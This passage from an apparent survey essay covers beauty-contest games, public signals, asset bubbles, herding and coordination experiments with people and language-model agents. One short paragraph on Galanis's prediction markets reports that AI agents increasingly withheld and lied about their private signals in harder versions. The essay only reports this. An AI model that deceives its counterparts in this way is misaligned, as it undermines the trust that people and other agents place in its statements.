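Participants overreacted to the public signal, but less than equilibrium predicts. Cornand and Heinemann describe the behaviour as close to two steps of reasoning, though the averages at r = 0.25 and r = 0.5 fall below even that level. When participants had to guess what their partners expected θ to be, they underestimated how much the public signal revealed about their partners' beliefs. This error explains only part of the gap between their behaviour and equilibrium. At r = 1 only matching mattered, so a pair could have scored perfectly by always choosing the public signal, but participants still gave their private signals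 about a fifth of the weight.

Limited reasoning also changes the welfare result. Cornand and Heinemann show that if agents take two steps of reasoning, a more precise public signal always helps in Morris and Shin's game. This fits the rule about doubling, because a two-step reasoner gives the public signal 1 + r(1 − f) times the accurate weight. That factor is always less than two, so a public signal can't leave such agents worse off than having none.

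People may also misjudge how accurate a signal is. Cornand and Baeriswyl (2014), in *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest*, separated that mistake from the desire to match. In each round, 108 participants in Lyon first estimated θ and then made a choice in the game, in groups of six. Private signals were always within 10 of θ, while the public signal was within 5, 10 or 20. These are the weights on the public signal:

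| Largest public error | Estimate of θ: accurate / observed | Choice, r = 0.5: equilibrium / observed | Choice, r = 0.85: equilibrium / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.09 / 0.36 | 0.16 / 0.48 | 0.39 / 0.61 |

Participants always gave the public signal more weight in their choices than in their estimates, so the desire to match had an effect. But their errors about the signal's accuracy often had a larger one. They gave a very accurate public signal less weight in the game than its accuracy alone justified, and they gave a poor one far more than even the equilibrium weight. So the finding that people overreact less than theory predicts doesn't extend to poor public signals, which are the ones that can do harm. The design may explain some of this, because participants had to choose a number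 between their two signals. When the correct weight was 0.09, a careless answer could be much too high but only slightly too low.

*Public information and the concern for coordination* (Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira, 2020) also found that behaviour departed from theory when private information was much more precise than public information.

### Telling fewer people, or telling them less clearly

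A central bank can limit its disclosure without staying silent, either by informing only some agents or by speaking ambiguously enough that each agent hears something slightly different. *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2012) shows that the two methods are equivalent in theory, and that either can improve on full disclosure even when the public signal is more accurate than the private ones. For example, suppose r is 0.9 and the signals are equally precise. If the average squared error is 1 without a public signal, it is 0.83 when everyone sees one and 0.72 when only 74% of agents do.

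Baeriswyl and Cornand tested both methods on 126 students in groups of seven, with r at 0.85. With equally accurate public and private signals, students gave the public signal an average weight of 0.68 when everyone saw it, compared with 0.87 in equilibrium. The weight fell to 0.48 when only five of the seven saw the signal, and to 0.50 when all seven saw it with separate noise added for each student. Both of these lower figures almost exactly match the theoretical predictions, and Baeriswyl and Cornand conclude that the methods work equally well.

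The details are less encouraging. The average fell automatically because the two uninformed members had to choose their private signals. The five informed members gave the public signal a weight of 0.67, almost the same as before, although in theory the weight should have fallen from 0.87 to 0.70. The added noise made the signal less accurate, so it warranted a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.50, but the excess over the warranted weight fell only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.15. People seem to have paid little attention to how many others had seen the signal or how clearly they had seen it.

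### Language models that see more of one another

Two studies from November 2026 varied what language-model agents in a group could see. Both found games in which more information left the group worse off. Neither measured how much weight agents gave to a public signal, although Yang measured this for Q-learning agents.

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small 2024 model, Qwen 2.5 7B, play six games for 20 rounds each. By default, an agent saw only its own history and a summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added up to 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past choices. With 90 links, every agent could see the past choices of all the others.

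More links tended to help, or made no difference, in three games: one about exploring options with unknown payoffs, one about reaching a target sum together, and a stag hunt. They tended to lower welfare in the other three. In a public-goods game, where each agent gains by letting the others contribute, the group did best with no links. More links also hurt in a version where contributions had to reach a threshold, and in a game where agents decided whether to visit a venue that is enjoyable only when uncrowded. When the researchers fixed the number of links at 40, their arrangement mattered only in these last three games. Two clusters joined by a bridge did worst, because harmful behaviour could become entrenched within a cluster.

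Ilami and Heydari attribute these results to imitation. In their model, an agent moves part of the way from its last choice towards the average past choice of the agents it can see, and part of the way towards a target set by the game. If agents are copying free-riding, it spreads faster when they have more links.

Morris and Shin's agents rely on a public signal because the others can see it too and because they gain by matching each other. An imitator needs neither reason, and it responds to a choice in the same way whether everybody can see it or only the imitator can. In a standard public-goods game, contributing nothing earns an agent the most in any single round whatever the others do, so it has no reason to match them. The harm from imitation comes from what the agents copy, whereas in Morris and Shin's model the harm comes from noise in the signal.

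The choice logs partly support the imitation account. In five games, agents moved towards the earlier choices of those they observed, and in the crowding game they moved away from them. But in a public-goods game, an agent that contributes only as long as it expects others to contribute would show the same pattern, and that agent does have beliefs about the others. The division of the games into two groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test comparing them gives a p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible with three games in each group.

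Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten newer models in trading, bargaining and auctions, with copies of the same model playing one another. The agents knew their own values for the goods. In one condition they also learned how the other agents' values ranked, and in another they learned the exact figures. The table gives some of the results as a percentage of the largest possible joint gains:

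| Setting | Model | With rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 98 | 91 |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97 | 88 |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 69 | 79 |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72 | 86 |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95 | 64 |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97 | 62 |

In the trades, exact values helped Claude Sonnet 5 find better exchanges. GPT-6 Sol found nearly all the gains with rankings alone. When it had exact values, it made more offers that increased its own share but reduced the total.

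In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers named their prices simultaneously, and a pair traded only if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and the seller's cost is 30. If each knows the other's figure and tries to keep most of the gain, the buyer may offer 40 while the seller asks for 80, and they lose a trade worth 60. If they were the only two in the market, any price from 30 to 90 would be an equilibrium if both named it. Knowing the exact values therefore removes all doubt about the fundamental but not the strategic uncertainty about what price the other will name. Losing a trade this way isn't overreaction in Morris and Shin's sense, because the information contains no noise to overweight.

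More information helped one model and hurt another in a bargaining experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, who scored an equal split as 1 and no agreement as 0. When agents learned the exact values instead of only whether a profitable deal existed, GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

### How to test language models directly

Nobody seems to have published a test of Morris and Shin's game on language models. Studies of "beauty contests" among models, such as Teo's, use the number-guessing game, in which players receive no signals about a fundamental.

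*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, in which fifty agents decide whether to join a project. Each has a private value for joining, all see the same cost, and every participant adds a bonus to the payoff of everyone who joins. A higher cost deters some agents directly, and their absence then deters others. In equilibrium, raising the cost by 1 should remove 1.3 participants when the bonus is 0.25 and 4 when it is 0.75.

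When GPT-5 agents had no history, the cost caused a drop of about 1.1 in one case and 1.6 in the other. These figures are converted from the rescaled costs that Liu and colleagues report. The drop would have been 1 in both cases if each agent had assumed the others would ignore the cost, and 1.25 and 1.75 if the agents had reasoned one step further. By this measure GPT-5, like people, amplified public information much less than equilibrium requires. But the agents knew the cost exactly, and their private values were preferences rather than evidence, so the experiment doesn't test how a model weighs public evidence against private evidence.

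Cornand and Baeriswyl's design could be used for a direct test, because it collects an estimate of θ and a choice separately. If a model overweights the public signal in both, it has misjudged the signal's accuracy. If it overweights the signal only in its choice, it is responding to the other agents.

The test would also need a comparison that varies only who can see the signal. Some agents would learn that everyone has the same forecast, and others that each agent has a different forecast of equal accuracy. With r at 0.5, a model that reasons without limit should give the forecast a weight of 0.667 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A model that favours the forecast because it comes first in the prompt, or because it sounds official, would give it the same weight in both. Depth of reasoning would be easier to measure with a higher r. At 0.9, the weights for one to four steps of reasoning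 are 0.5, 0.725, 0.826 and 0.872, and the limit is 0.909.

A model might recognise the game and apply the published formula from memory. Morris and Shin's *Web Appendix for "Social Value of Public Information"* describes a two-player version where that formula doesn't work. The fundamental is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and each signal is right with a known probability, say 80%. Suppose the public signal is 1, an agent's private signal is 0, and r is 0.5. The agent's best estimate of the fundamental is 0.5. But its partner has also seen the public signal, so the agent should expect the partner's estimate to be about 0.72, and its own equilibrium choice is 0.63. If both of the agent's signals were private, the right choice would be 0.5.

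## Asset prices as forecasts of other traders' forecasts

In Morris and Shin's game, agents overweight a public signal because the game rewards them for matching one another. A trader who plans to sell soon has a similar reason to care what others think, even though she isn't rewarded for matching them. Suppose she believes a share is worth 120 but expects the next buyer to pay only 105. If she has to sell next week, she shouldn't pay more than 105 today, however sure she is of her own estimate. The next buyer may also plan to sell soon, and would then care what the buyer after that will pay. Keynes compared investing to a newspaper beauty contest for this reason.

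### Why the average forecast of a forecast is different

If your best estimate of a share's value is 110, your best guess of your estimate tomorrow is also 110, because you would already have made any change you could foresee. This is the law of iterated expectations. It holds for one person's forecasts, but Allen, Morris and Shin (2006) showed in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* that it fails for the average forecast of a group whose members have different information.

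Suppose traders see a public signal y of the fundamental θ, and each also has a private signal. The precisions are α and β, as in Morris and Shin's game. If everyone forecasts the average forecast, and so on until there are k layers, the result is on average

[1 − (β/(α + β))^k] · y + (β/(α + β))^k · θ

When the signals are equally precise, β/(α + β) is 1/2. The weight on the public signal is 1/2 in the average forecast of θ, 3/4 in the average forecast of that average, and 7/8 at the next level.

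For example, suppose the public signal is 100 and the fundamental θ is 120. Private signals average 120, so traders who weight the two signals equally forecast θ at 110 on average. Their forecasts of that average have a mean of 105, and each further layer of forecasts again halves the distance to 100, as in Morris and Shin's game.

Now suppose the asset pays out θ after three rounds of trading, and each trader buys in one round and sells in the next. The price in each round is the average forecast of what the asset will fetch in the next:

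| | What buyers are forecasting | Weight on the public signal | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | The round 2 price | 7/8 | 102.5 |
| Round 2 | The round 3 price | 3/4 | 105 |
| Round 3 | The payout | 1/2 | 110 |
| Payout | | 0 | 120 |

The average trader thinks the asset is worth 110 in every round, yet the price starts at 102.5. The price depends heavily on the public signal, so it approaches the fundamental slowly. Traders can't profit from the steady climb because they can't predict it. For example, in round 1, a trader with a private signal of 120 expects a round 2 price of 102.5, the same price she pays in round 1. Allen and colleagues point out that this drift resembles the momentum that researchers find in real asset prices over 1 to 12 months.

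The table leaves out what traders could learn from prices. In the full model, they see all past and current prices, but random changes in the asset's supply keep those prices from revealing θ exactly. On average, prices lie between the path in the table and the average forecast of θ. In every round but the last, they are still further from θ than the average forecast is. More risk-averse traders trade less aggressively on their private signals, so prices reveal less and their path moves closer to the one in the table.

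### When horizons lengthen or information is shared

The result depends on traders having short horizons. Allen and colleagues also solved a two-round version in which the same traders stay until the payout. When supply is very noisy, the average price in that version is the same in both rounds. In the example it would be 110, whereas it would start at 105 if traders had short horizons. Traders who can wait for the payout don't depend on what the next buyer will pay. But a weaker form of the effect returns if only some traders might have to sell early. Allen and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that the length of traders' horizons may not affect prices very much.

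The gap also depends on dispersed information. If all traders see the same signals, they all make the same forecast, and each knows that the next buyer will use it too. Forecasting other traders' forecasts then changes nothing, and the price equals the shared forecast. The gap also closes if traders hardly mind risk or have nearly perfect private signals, because they then trade so aggressively that the price reveals the fundamental.

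This effect therefore cannot arise in a market of identical language models reading identical data. If prices in such a market differ from fundamental value, the cause must be something else, such as the agents' beliefs about what the others will do. Allen and colleagues' model also doesn't produce the best-known kind of bubble, where prices soar and then crash.

### Two experiments that disagree about bubbles

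People reliably produce such bubbles in the laboratory, even when everyone can calculate what the asset is worth. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran a standard version of this experiment on six models from 2023 and 2024. In each market, 20 copies of one model traded for 30 periods. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Every period, cash earned 5% interest and shares paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. This equals the average dividend divided by the interest rate (0.7/0.05), so a share's fundamental value was 14 throughout.

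The table gives the typical distance between the price and 14, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error that Henning and colleagues report:

| Market | Typical distance from 14 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to the fundamental |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to the fundamental |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Too low, then a recovery |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble and crash |
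| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise without a crash |
| People (average of 19 markets) | 20.7 | Large bubble |

Henning and colleagues conclude that language models are mostly "textbook-rational" and can't stand in for people in such experiments. Three of the six models did produce something like a bubble, but even the largest was small compared with bubbles in human markets. The researchers also ran three markets that each included four copies of every model. Prices stayed near the fundamental value in two of these markets, and the third had a noticeable bubble.

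Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found much larger bubbles. Their experiment comes closer to Keynes's contest because the agents only make forecasts. In each of 50 periods, six agents predict the next period's price, and a formula turns their predictions into the current price:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

In the price formula, 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects 5% interest, so the fundamental value is 60. If every agent forecasts 60, the price is 60. If every agent forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so even forecasts far above the fundamental value turn out to be nearly correct. An agent earns up to 1,300 points a period for accuracy, and nothing if its forecast is off by 7 or more. The agents know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula.

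Saxena and colleagues tested each of 15 models in markets of six copies, and counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Four models (o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B) formed bubbles in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. Prices in the Qwen3-14B markets peaked at about 920 on average. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment also had a bubble. Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 every time, and GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed very close to 60. The remaining seven models formed no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

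The researchers suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can extrapolate an accelerating trend but don't settle on the fundamental value. Qwen3-14B fits this account, since it stopped forming bubbles when the researchers turned off its extended reasoning. o3 fits less well because it is a stronger model and still formed bubbles, though they burst quickly and mostly grew no faster than 5% a period, the rate at which a bubble can be consistent with rational expectations.

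### What explains the difference

The two experiments have no model in common, so some of the difference may come from the choice of models. The rules probably matter as well. Henning's agents could keep a share until the end and get 14 for it, so an agent that paid 40 needed to sell it to someone else. Saxena's agents had no final payout and no money to lose. They earned points only for predicting the next price, so an agent that forecast the fundamental value of 60 during a bubble earned nothing. But people form bubbles under both sets of rules, so a final payout doesn't always prevent them. Running the same models under both would show how much the rules affect the results.

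Agents in both experiments learned the price after every period, so access to past prices can't explain the difference. Models used this information very differently, as Saxena and colleagues showed by mixing them. They ran 50 markets with one agent each from Qwen3-14B, OLMO-Think, R1-Llama, Gemma, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Only Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think form bubbles in single-model markets, yet about half of the mixed markets had one, sometimes after 25 calm periods. If Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have gone above about 657, even with the other four at the maximum permitted forecast of 1,000. Prices went well above that, so at least one of the two must have raised its forecasts too.

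The agents in both experiments didn't know which models they were trading with. Henning's agents knew nothing about their counterparties' identities, and Saxena's knew only that other participants were advising other pension funds. This could matter because Kim found that many models guess lower numbers in guessing games when they learn that their opponents are AI. An agent that expects sophisticated opponents might stay at 60 for longer, and one that expects ordinary human investors might extrapolate sooner. Neither experiment tested this by varying what agents were told about the other traders.

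*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports another simulated market in which all the traders were language models. They showed many of the behavioural patterns known from human investors. The paper also shows that prompts can change those patterns, so claims that AI traders are rational, or that they behave like people, need to specify the prompt as well as the model.

### One forecaster among five trend-followers

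The clearest evidence on whether agents forecast one another comes from markets where Saxena and colleagues placed one stronger agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend after those forecasts earned little. GPT-5 Mini blended the fundamental value with the trend before dropping the fundamental value. Gemini-3-Flash soon began writing about how the other agents made their predictions, and it based its own forecasts on what it predicted they would forecast next.

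| Sixth agent | Its earnings per period | Average earnings of the five Qwen agents | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | | | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Gemini's method earned more and made bubbles sharper, while GPT-5 Mini's caution made them milder. An agent that correctly expects the others to forecast a rise has to forecast one too, which pushes the price up further. Better higher-order beliefs can therefore make a market less stable.

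Gemini had some help from memory. It sometimes referred to the price formula, which wasn't in its prompt, and it could identify the original 2008 experiment when asked. Saxena and colleagues compare this to an experienced trader using past knowledge, and note that Gemini didn't just expect a bubble from the start. Gemini's use of memory complicates the comparison with GPT-5 Mini, which also recognised the experiment when asked but showed no sign of using that knowledge during the game. Gemini's forecasts were also far from perfect, earning well under half of the maximum.

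### Following the crowd when the price lags behind

A trader who ignores other people's trades can look very rational in one market but make mistakes in another. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested language models in a herding experiment that economists had earlier run with financial professionals, and reported the results in a Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. Traders act one after another. Each gets a private signal about the asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. A market maker adjusts the price after each trade.

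Suppose the asset is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, and each private signal is right 70% of the time. Two traders have bought, and the third has a bad signal. Counting two good signals and one bad one, the third trader should value the asset at 70. What it should do depends on how the market maker interpreted the purchases:

| Market maker's view of each purchase | Price | A trader that learns from the purchases | A trader that ignores them |
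|---|---|---|---|
| It reveals a good signal | 84 | Values the asset at 70 and sells | Values the asset at 30 and sells |
| It has a 14% chance of reflecting information | 56 | Values the asset at 70 and buys | Values the asset at 30 and sells |

In the first row, the price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, so a trader is correct to follow its own signal. In the second, the price does not yet fully reflect that information, so the third trader does better by following the crowd against its own signal. The original experiment included both situations.

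The agents made rational decisions 56% to 92% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The agents' figures are averages over several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The agents relied mostly on their private signals and paid less attention to the trend. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding. Prompts that explicitly guided the agents to maximise their profits could also get them to herd when herding was optimal.

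These models could learn from other agents' trades, but they needed some encouragement to act on what they learned. When the price is up to date, a model that habitually trusts its own signal gets the right answer without thinking about the other agents, so good results in that case are weak evidence of higher-order beliefs. The habit may also not protect against bubbles like those in Saxena's markets, where the agents had no private signals.

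### Whether prices collect what traders know

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether language models can work out each other's private information from prices. Three agents take turns trading in a prediction market, where a share pays 1 if the answer to a question is Yes and 0 if it is No. The answer depends on three signals, each equally likely to be Yes or No. An automatic market maker sets prices so that a trader who cares only about its current trade does best by moving the price to its own estimate of the probability of Yes. The traders' combined information always determines the answer, and theory predicts that in any equilibrium the price will reach the share's true value.

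In the first three of Galanis's four versions, each trader sees one signal. In the "Very Hard" version, each sees the other two traders' signals but not its own. All three signals are Yes, and the share pays only if exactly two are. The first trader sees two Yes signals and can't tell whether its own is Yes, so it sets the price at 0.5. If it had seen two No signals, it would have known the share would not pay and set the price at 0, so the second trader knows that at least one of the signals the first trader saw is Yes. The second trader also sees two Yes signals and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third trader's signal had been No, the second trader would have known that exactly two signals were Yes and moved the price to 1. Because it did not, the third trader can conclude that all three are Yes, and should move the price to 0. It has to learn this from a price that did not change, much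 as the diners with messy faces learn from seeing that nobody has wiped their face.

The table compares the four most capable teams from the first wave, in January 2026, with four teams of newer models in April (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a mixture). A market counts as correct if its final price was within 0.1 of the right answer. The fourth column shows what the last trader would do if it used only the signals it saw and learned nothing from the price:

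| Version | The share pays if | Right price | Last trader's price if it ignores the others | Correct, January | Correct, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two signals are Yes | 1 | 0.75 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | All three are Yes (one is No) | 0 | 0 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are Yes | 1 | 0.25 | 44% | 51% |
| Very Hard | Exactly two are Yes | 0 | 0.5 | 22% | 17% |

The perfect score in the Medium version is weak evidence of reasoning about others, because the last trader sees the No signal, which reveals the answer without the price. The Easy and Hard versions are better tests, and the newer models did somewhat better in both. In the Very Hard version, 66% of the April markets ended within 0.1 of 0.5, where they would end if no trader learned from the others. Weaker models were more often confidently wrong. Galanis concludes that more capable models replaced confident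 errors with indecision, and that the agents, much like people, struggle when a problem needs more than two levels of reasoning about others.

However, each version used only one combination of signals, so these scores don't show how well a model would do across all cases where the same kind of reasoning applies.

Neither strategic prompting nor public comments had a significant effect on accuracy. The strategic prompts instructed agents to maximise their profits over all rounds and to consider how their trades would affect other agents' beliefs, while the other prompts instructed them to think only about the current round. In half of the configurations, agents could also post comments. The experiment was large enough to detect a modest effect of comments, but only a large effect of strategic prompting.

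Theory predicts both null results because it assumes that the market will find the answer without comments. That assumption usually failed in the harder versions, where honest comments would have given everyone the answer. Galanis had another language model classify the comments, and found more withholding and lying in the harder versions. An agent loses nothing by revealing its signals on its own last turn, but the first two traders were hardly more open then. Agents were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, even when more rounds remained. They seem to have been reacting to familiar numbers in the prompt rather than planning ahead.

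### Telling a good forecaster from one that ignores the others

If six copies of Gemini-3-Flash all forecast 60, each may expect the others to forecast 60, or each may calculate the fundamental value without thinking about the others. Both would produce the same price and perfect accuracy, so accurate forecasts don't show whether the agents are reasoning about each other. The same is true in Henning's markets. GPT-4o's predictions of the next price were off by only 0.04 on average, compared with 1.54 for people, but the price barely moved, which made it easy to predict.

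Changing the other traders is one way to separate the two explanations. An agent that ignores them will keep forecasting 60 even when they are trend-followers, and neither Gemini-3-Flash nor GPT-5 Mini did. But an agent can also change its forecast by extrapolating from past prices, without any belief about who produces them. To rule this out, experimenters could describe the other traders before the first period, when there are no past prices. If the description changes an agent's first forecast, the agent must be using a belief about the others.

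Experimenters could also ask each agent for three numbers in every period: the asset's fundamental value, the next price, and the average of the others' forecasts. During a bubble, an agent that understands the market should give a low fundamental value but high numbers for the other two. An agent that has lost track of the fundamental would give high numbers for all three. These answers would be more useful if agents act on them, and *Dissecting AI Trading* found a notably tight link between its agents' stated expectations and their trades. Sobotka and colleagues found looser links in simpler games, so experimenters would have to check the link for each model.

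Profits can also help, as long as the agents differ. Gemini 3 Flash was the only one of the eight January models to make money on average in Galanis's markets, which fits the skill it showed among the Qwen agents. In Henning's mixed markets, by contrast, GPT-4o finished with 671 units, slightly less than the 679 an agent would have had without trading. The differences between models there were small, but GPT-4o's accuracy about the fundamental didn't give it an advantage over less accurate traders.

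A sharper test, based on Allen and colleagues' model, would give each agent a public signal of 100 and an equally precise private signal of 120, and vary only how many times the asset changes hands before it pays out. None of these experiments did this. An agent that ignores the other traders would offer 110 every time. An agent that forecasts their forecasts should offer 110 if it will receive the payout itself, 105 if it has to sell to someone who will, and 102.5 if there is one more buyer in between. An agent that considers only the next buyer's opinion of the payout would offer 105 in the last case too, so the offers would also show how many layers of forecasts an agent had considered.

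## Coordination between agents built on the same or different models

Some coordination problems offer no past behaviour to learn from. Suppose two people who can't communicate must each name a number from 1 to 100, and win a prize only if they name the same one. If both choose at random, they win one time in a hundred. Each of the hundred matching pairs is an equilibrium, and the payoffs don't favour any of them. But *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. People choose a focal point because each expects the others to find it the obvious choice.

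### Three reasons why two agents match

Two agents can give the same answer without any higher-order beliefs because they share a tendency. Suppose a model asked to name a city says Tokyo 70% of the time and Paris 30% of the time. Two copies answering independently will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), even if neither knows the other exists.

An agent can also work out what the other will find obvious. This takes at least a second-order belief, and it can lead the agent to choose something other than its habitual answer. For example, someone whose favourite number is 37 may still write down 1 because they expect the other person to find 1 more obvious.

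The third reason is that an agent may know the other is an identical copy, and so use its own answer to predict the other's. If both copies have exactly the same prompt and always give the same output for a given prompt, their answers are certain to match. In practice, copies in different roles have different prompts, and most models choose their words partly at random.

Shared habits are a disadvantage when agents need to make different choices. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms that use AI to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Together, the firms can hire half of the applicants. Each AI can study either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If both study CVs, 69% of the people hired are highly productive. If one studies CVs and the other studies letters, 73% are, because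 a good applicant with a misleading CV can still be hired on the basis of their letter.

Agents can spread out across options by choosing at random, whereas identical agents that never randomise always make the same choice. With 12 options, such as the months of the year, an agent that picks one at random avoids another agent's choice 11 times out of 12, whatever the other does.

### With and without a reward for matching

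Ballestero and colleagues separated habit from strategy by asking the same 12 open-ended questions, such as "name any city in the world", in three ways. In the first, any valid answer would do. In the second, a respondent earned a reward only for giving the same answer as another respondent, and in the third only for giving a different one. They put each question to 16 models from 2024 and 2025, 50 times per version, and to 301 people. The table gives the chance that two answers agree:

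| | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Habit accounts for most of the models' success at matching, but not all of it, since copies already agreed 58% of the time when they had no reason to. The models named the number 1 in 5.8% of their answers when any number would do, and in 78.8% when they had to match. The letter E rose from fifth place to about half of all answers. In both cases the models switched from their usual answers to one that another agent might find more obvious.

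A model could have learned from texts about coordination games to answer 1, which would be another habit triggered by the mention of a match. The effect of describing the partner fits this explanation. When the prompt said that the other player was an identical copy, agreement rose by only 1.7 percentage points in the matching version and fell by 2.0 in the differing version. The models' written reasoning changed much more, with frequent mentions of the copy and more discussion of randomising, but this had little effect on their answers.

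Results also varied widely between models. Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself 92% or 93% of the time in all three versions, so it hardly responded to the rewards. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with itself 89% of the time with no reward and 79% when rewarded for matching. One reason may be that the prompts included an instruction to think thoroughly only in the two versions with rewards. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the version without rewards, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% in the 14 models they could still test. The reward for matching therefore probably raised agreement by more than the table shows, and the reward for differing probably lowered it by less.

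The models could have given different answers from their copies more often than they did. Copies agreed 26% of the time when they were simply trying to differ, but 12% when Ballestero and colleagues had the same 14 models list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random. When the models were simply trying to differ, most of their written reasoning was about finding an obscure answer. A copy may well choose the same obscure answer, though the strategy is sensible for avoiding a match with a different model.

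### When the obvious answer is less obvious

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a blog post, describes a smaller test with 75 short prompts. Five models from different companies (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) each earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. Their average scores ranged from 1.64 to 1.84 out of 4, so two models agreed about 43% of the time. All five answered "7" to "A number between 1 and 10" and "pond" to "A minor lake". Grok 4 answered "Grok" to "An AI model", which the others were unlikely to say.

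One reader objected that the models were only echoing common patterns. The author replied by quoting Claude's reasoning, in which Claude explicitly looked for an answer that other models would also choose. This shows that Claude was trying to predict the others, but we can't tell how many matches the effort added, because the test had no version without a reward. In the experiment of Ballestero and colleagues, different models agreed 36% of the time when they weren't trying to match and 52% when they were, so habit alone could have produced about two-thirds of the matches they made when trying.

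Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 models with people on questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were either to just pick an answer, to guess what another respondent would pick, or to coordinate. The models agreed more than people did when just picking, but this difference shrank when they had to think about the other respondent. On the Nottingham questions, people clearly did better. The models had trouble with options that stand out for cultural reasons, and a prompt to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above.

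More reasoning didn't help. In its logs, gpt-oss-120B made increasingly elaborate arguments, then often chose the first option on the list. The list was shuffled separately for each agent, so one agent's first option might be another's last, and being first couldn't make an option focal for both.

### The Cat and Dog game

Focal points don't help when two conventions are equally good. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. Zero-shot coordination means that agents built separately have to work together the first time they meet, without any prior agreement about the task.

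In the Cat and Dog game, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob, who share all rewards. Alice sees either a cat or a dog on her side. She can switch on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, with no penalty for either. She can also remove the wall, for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob then either guesses the animal, for a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or stops for a reward of 0.5. If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, so the pair is sure to get a net reward of 5.

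Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability q that Bob will read the light the way she means it. If Bob guesses, signalling is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

This is more than 5 only if q is above three-quarters. Two strangers have no reason to prefer "on means cat" to "on means dog", so q should be one half and the signal is worth nothing. By the same reasoning, if Bob sees only the light, he should stop and take 0.5, so Alice should remove the wall.

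Most of the models signalled instead. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer one convention, but then argued that a light that is on usually means a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was a dog. Each model had a belief about what the other would find obvious, and at least one of those beliefs was wrong.

As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so the light carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy in both roles.

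Hayler and colleagues then added a line to the prompt saying that the partner was an identical instance of the same model. GPT-5.2 now removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on. Signalling to a copy can make sense, and Gemini 3 Pro did well when paired with itself because it always used "on means cat". But Bob's prompt differs from Alice's, so Alice has to predict what she would conclude in his place, and her signal has to depend on the animal. Knowing that its partner was a copy made GPT-5.2 more confident in a convention that didn't exist. It turned the light on for cats and dogs alike, so even a Bob who thought exactly as Alice did could have done no better than chance by guessing.

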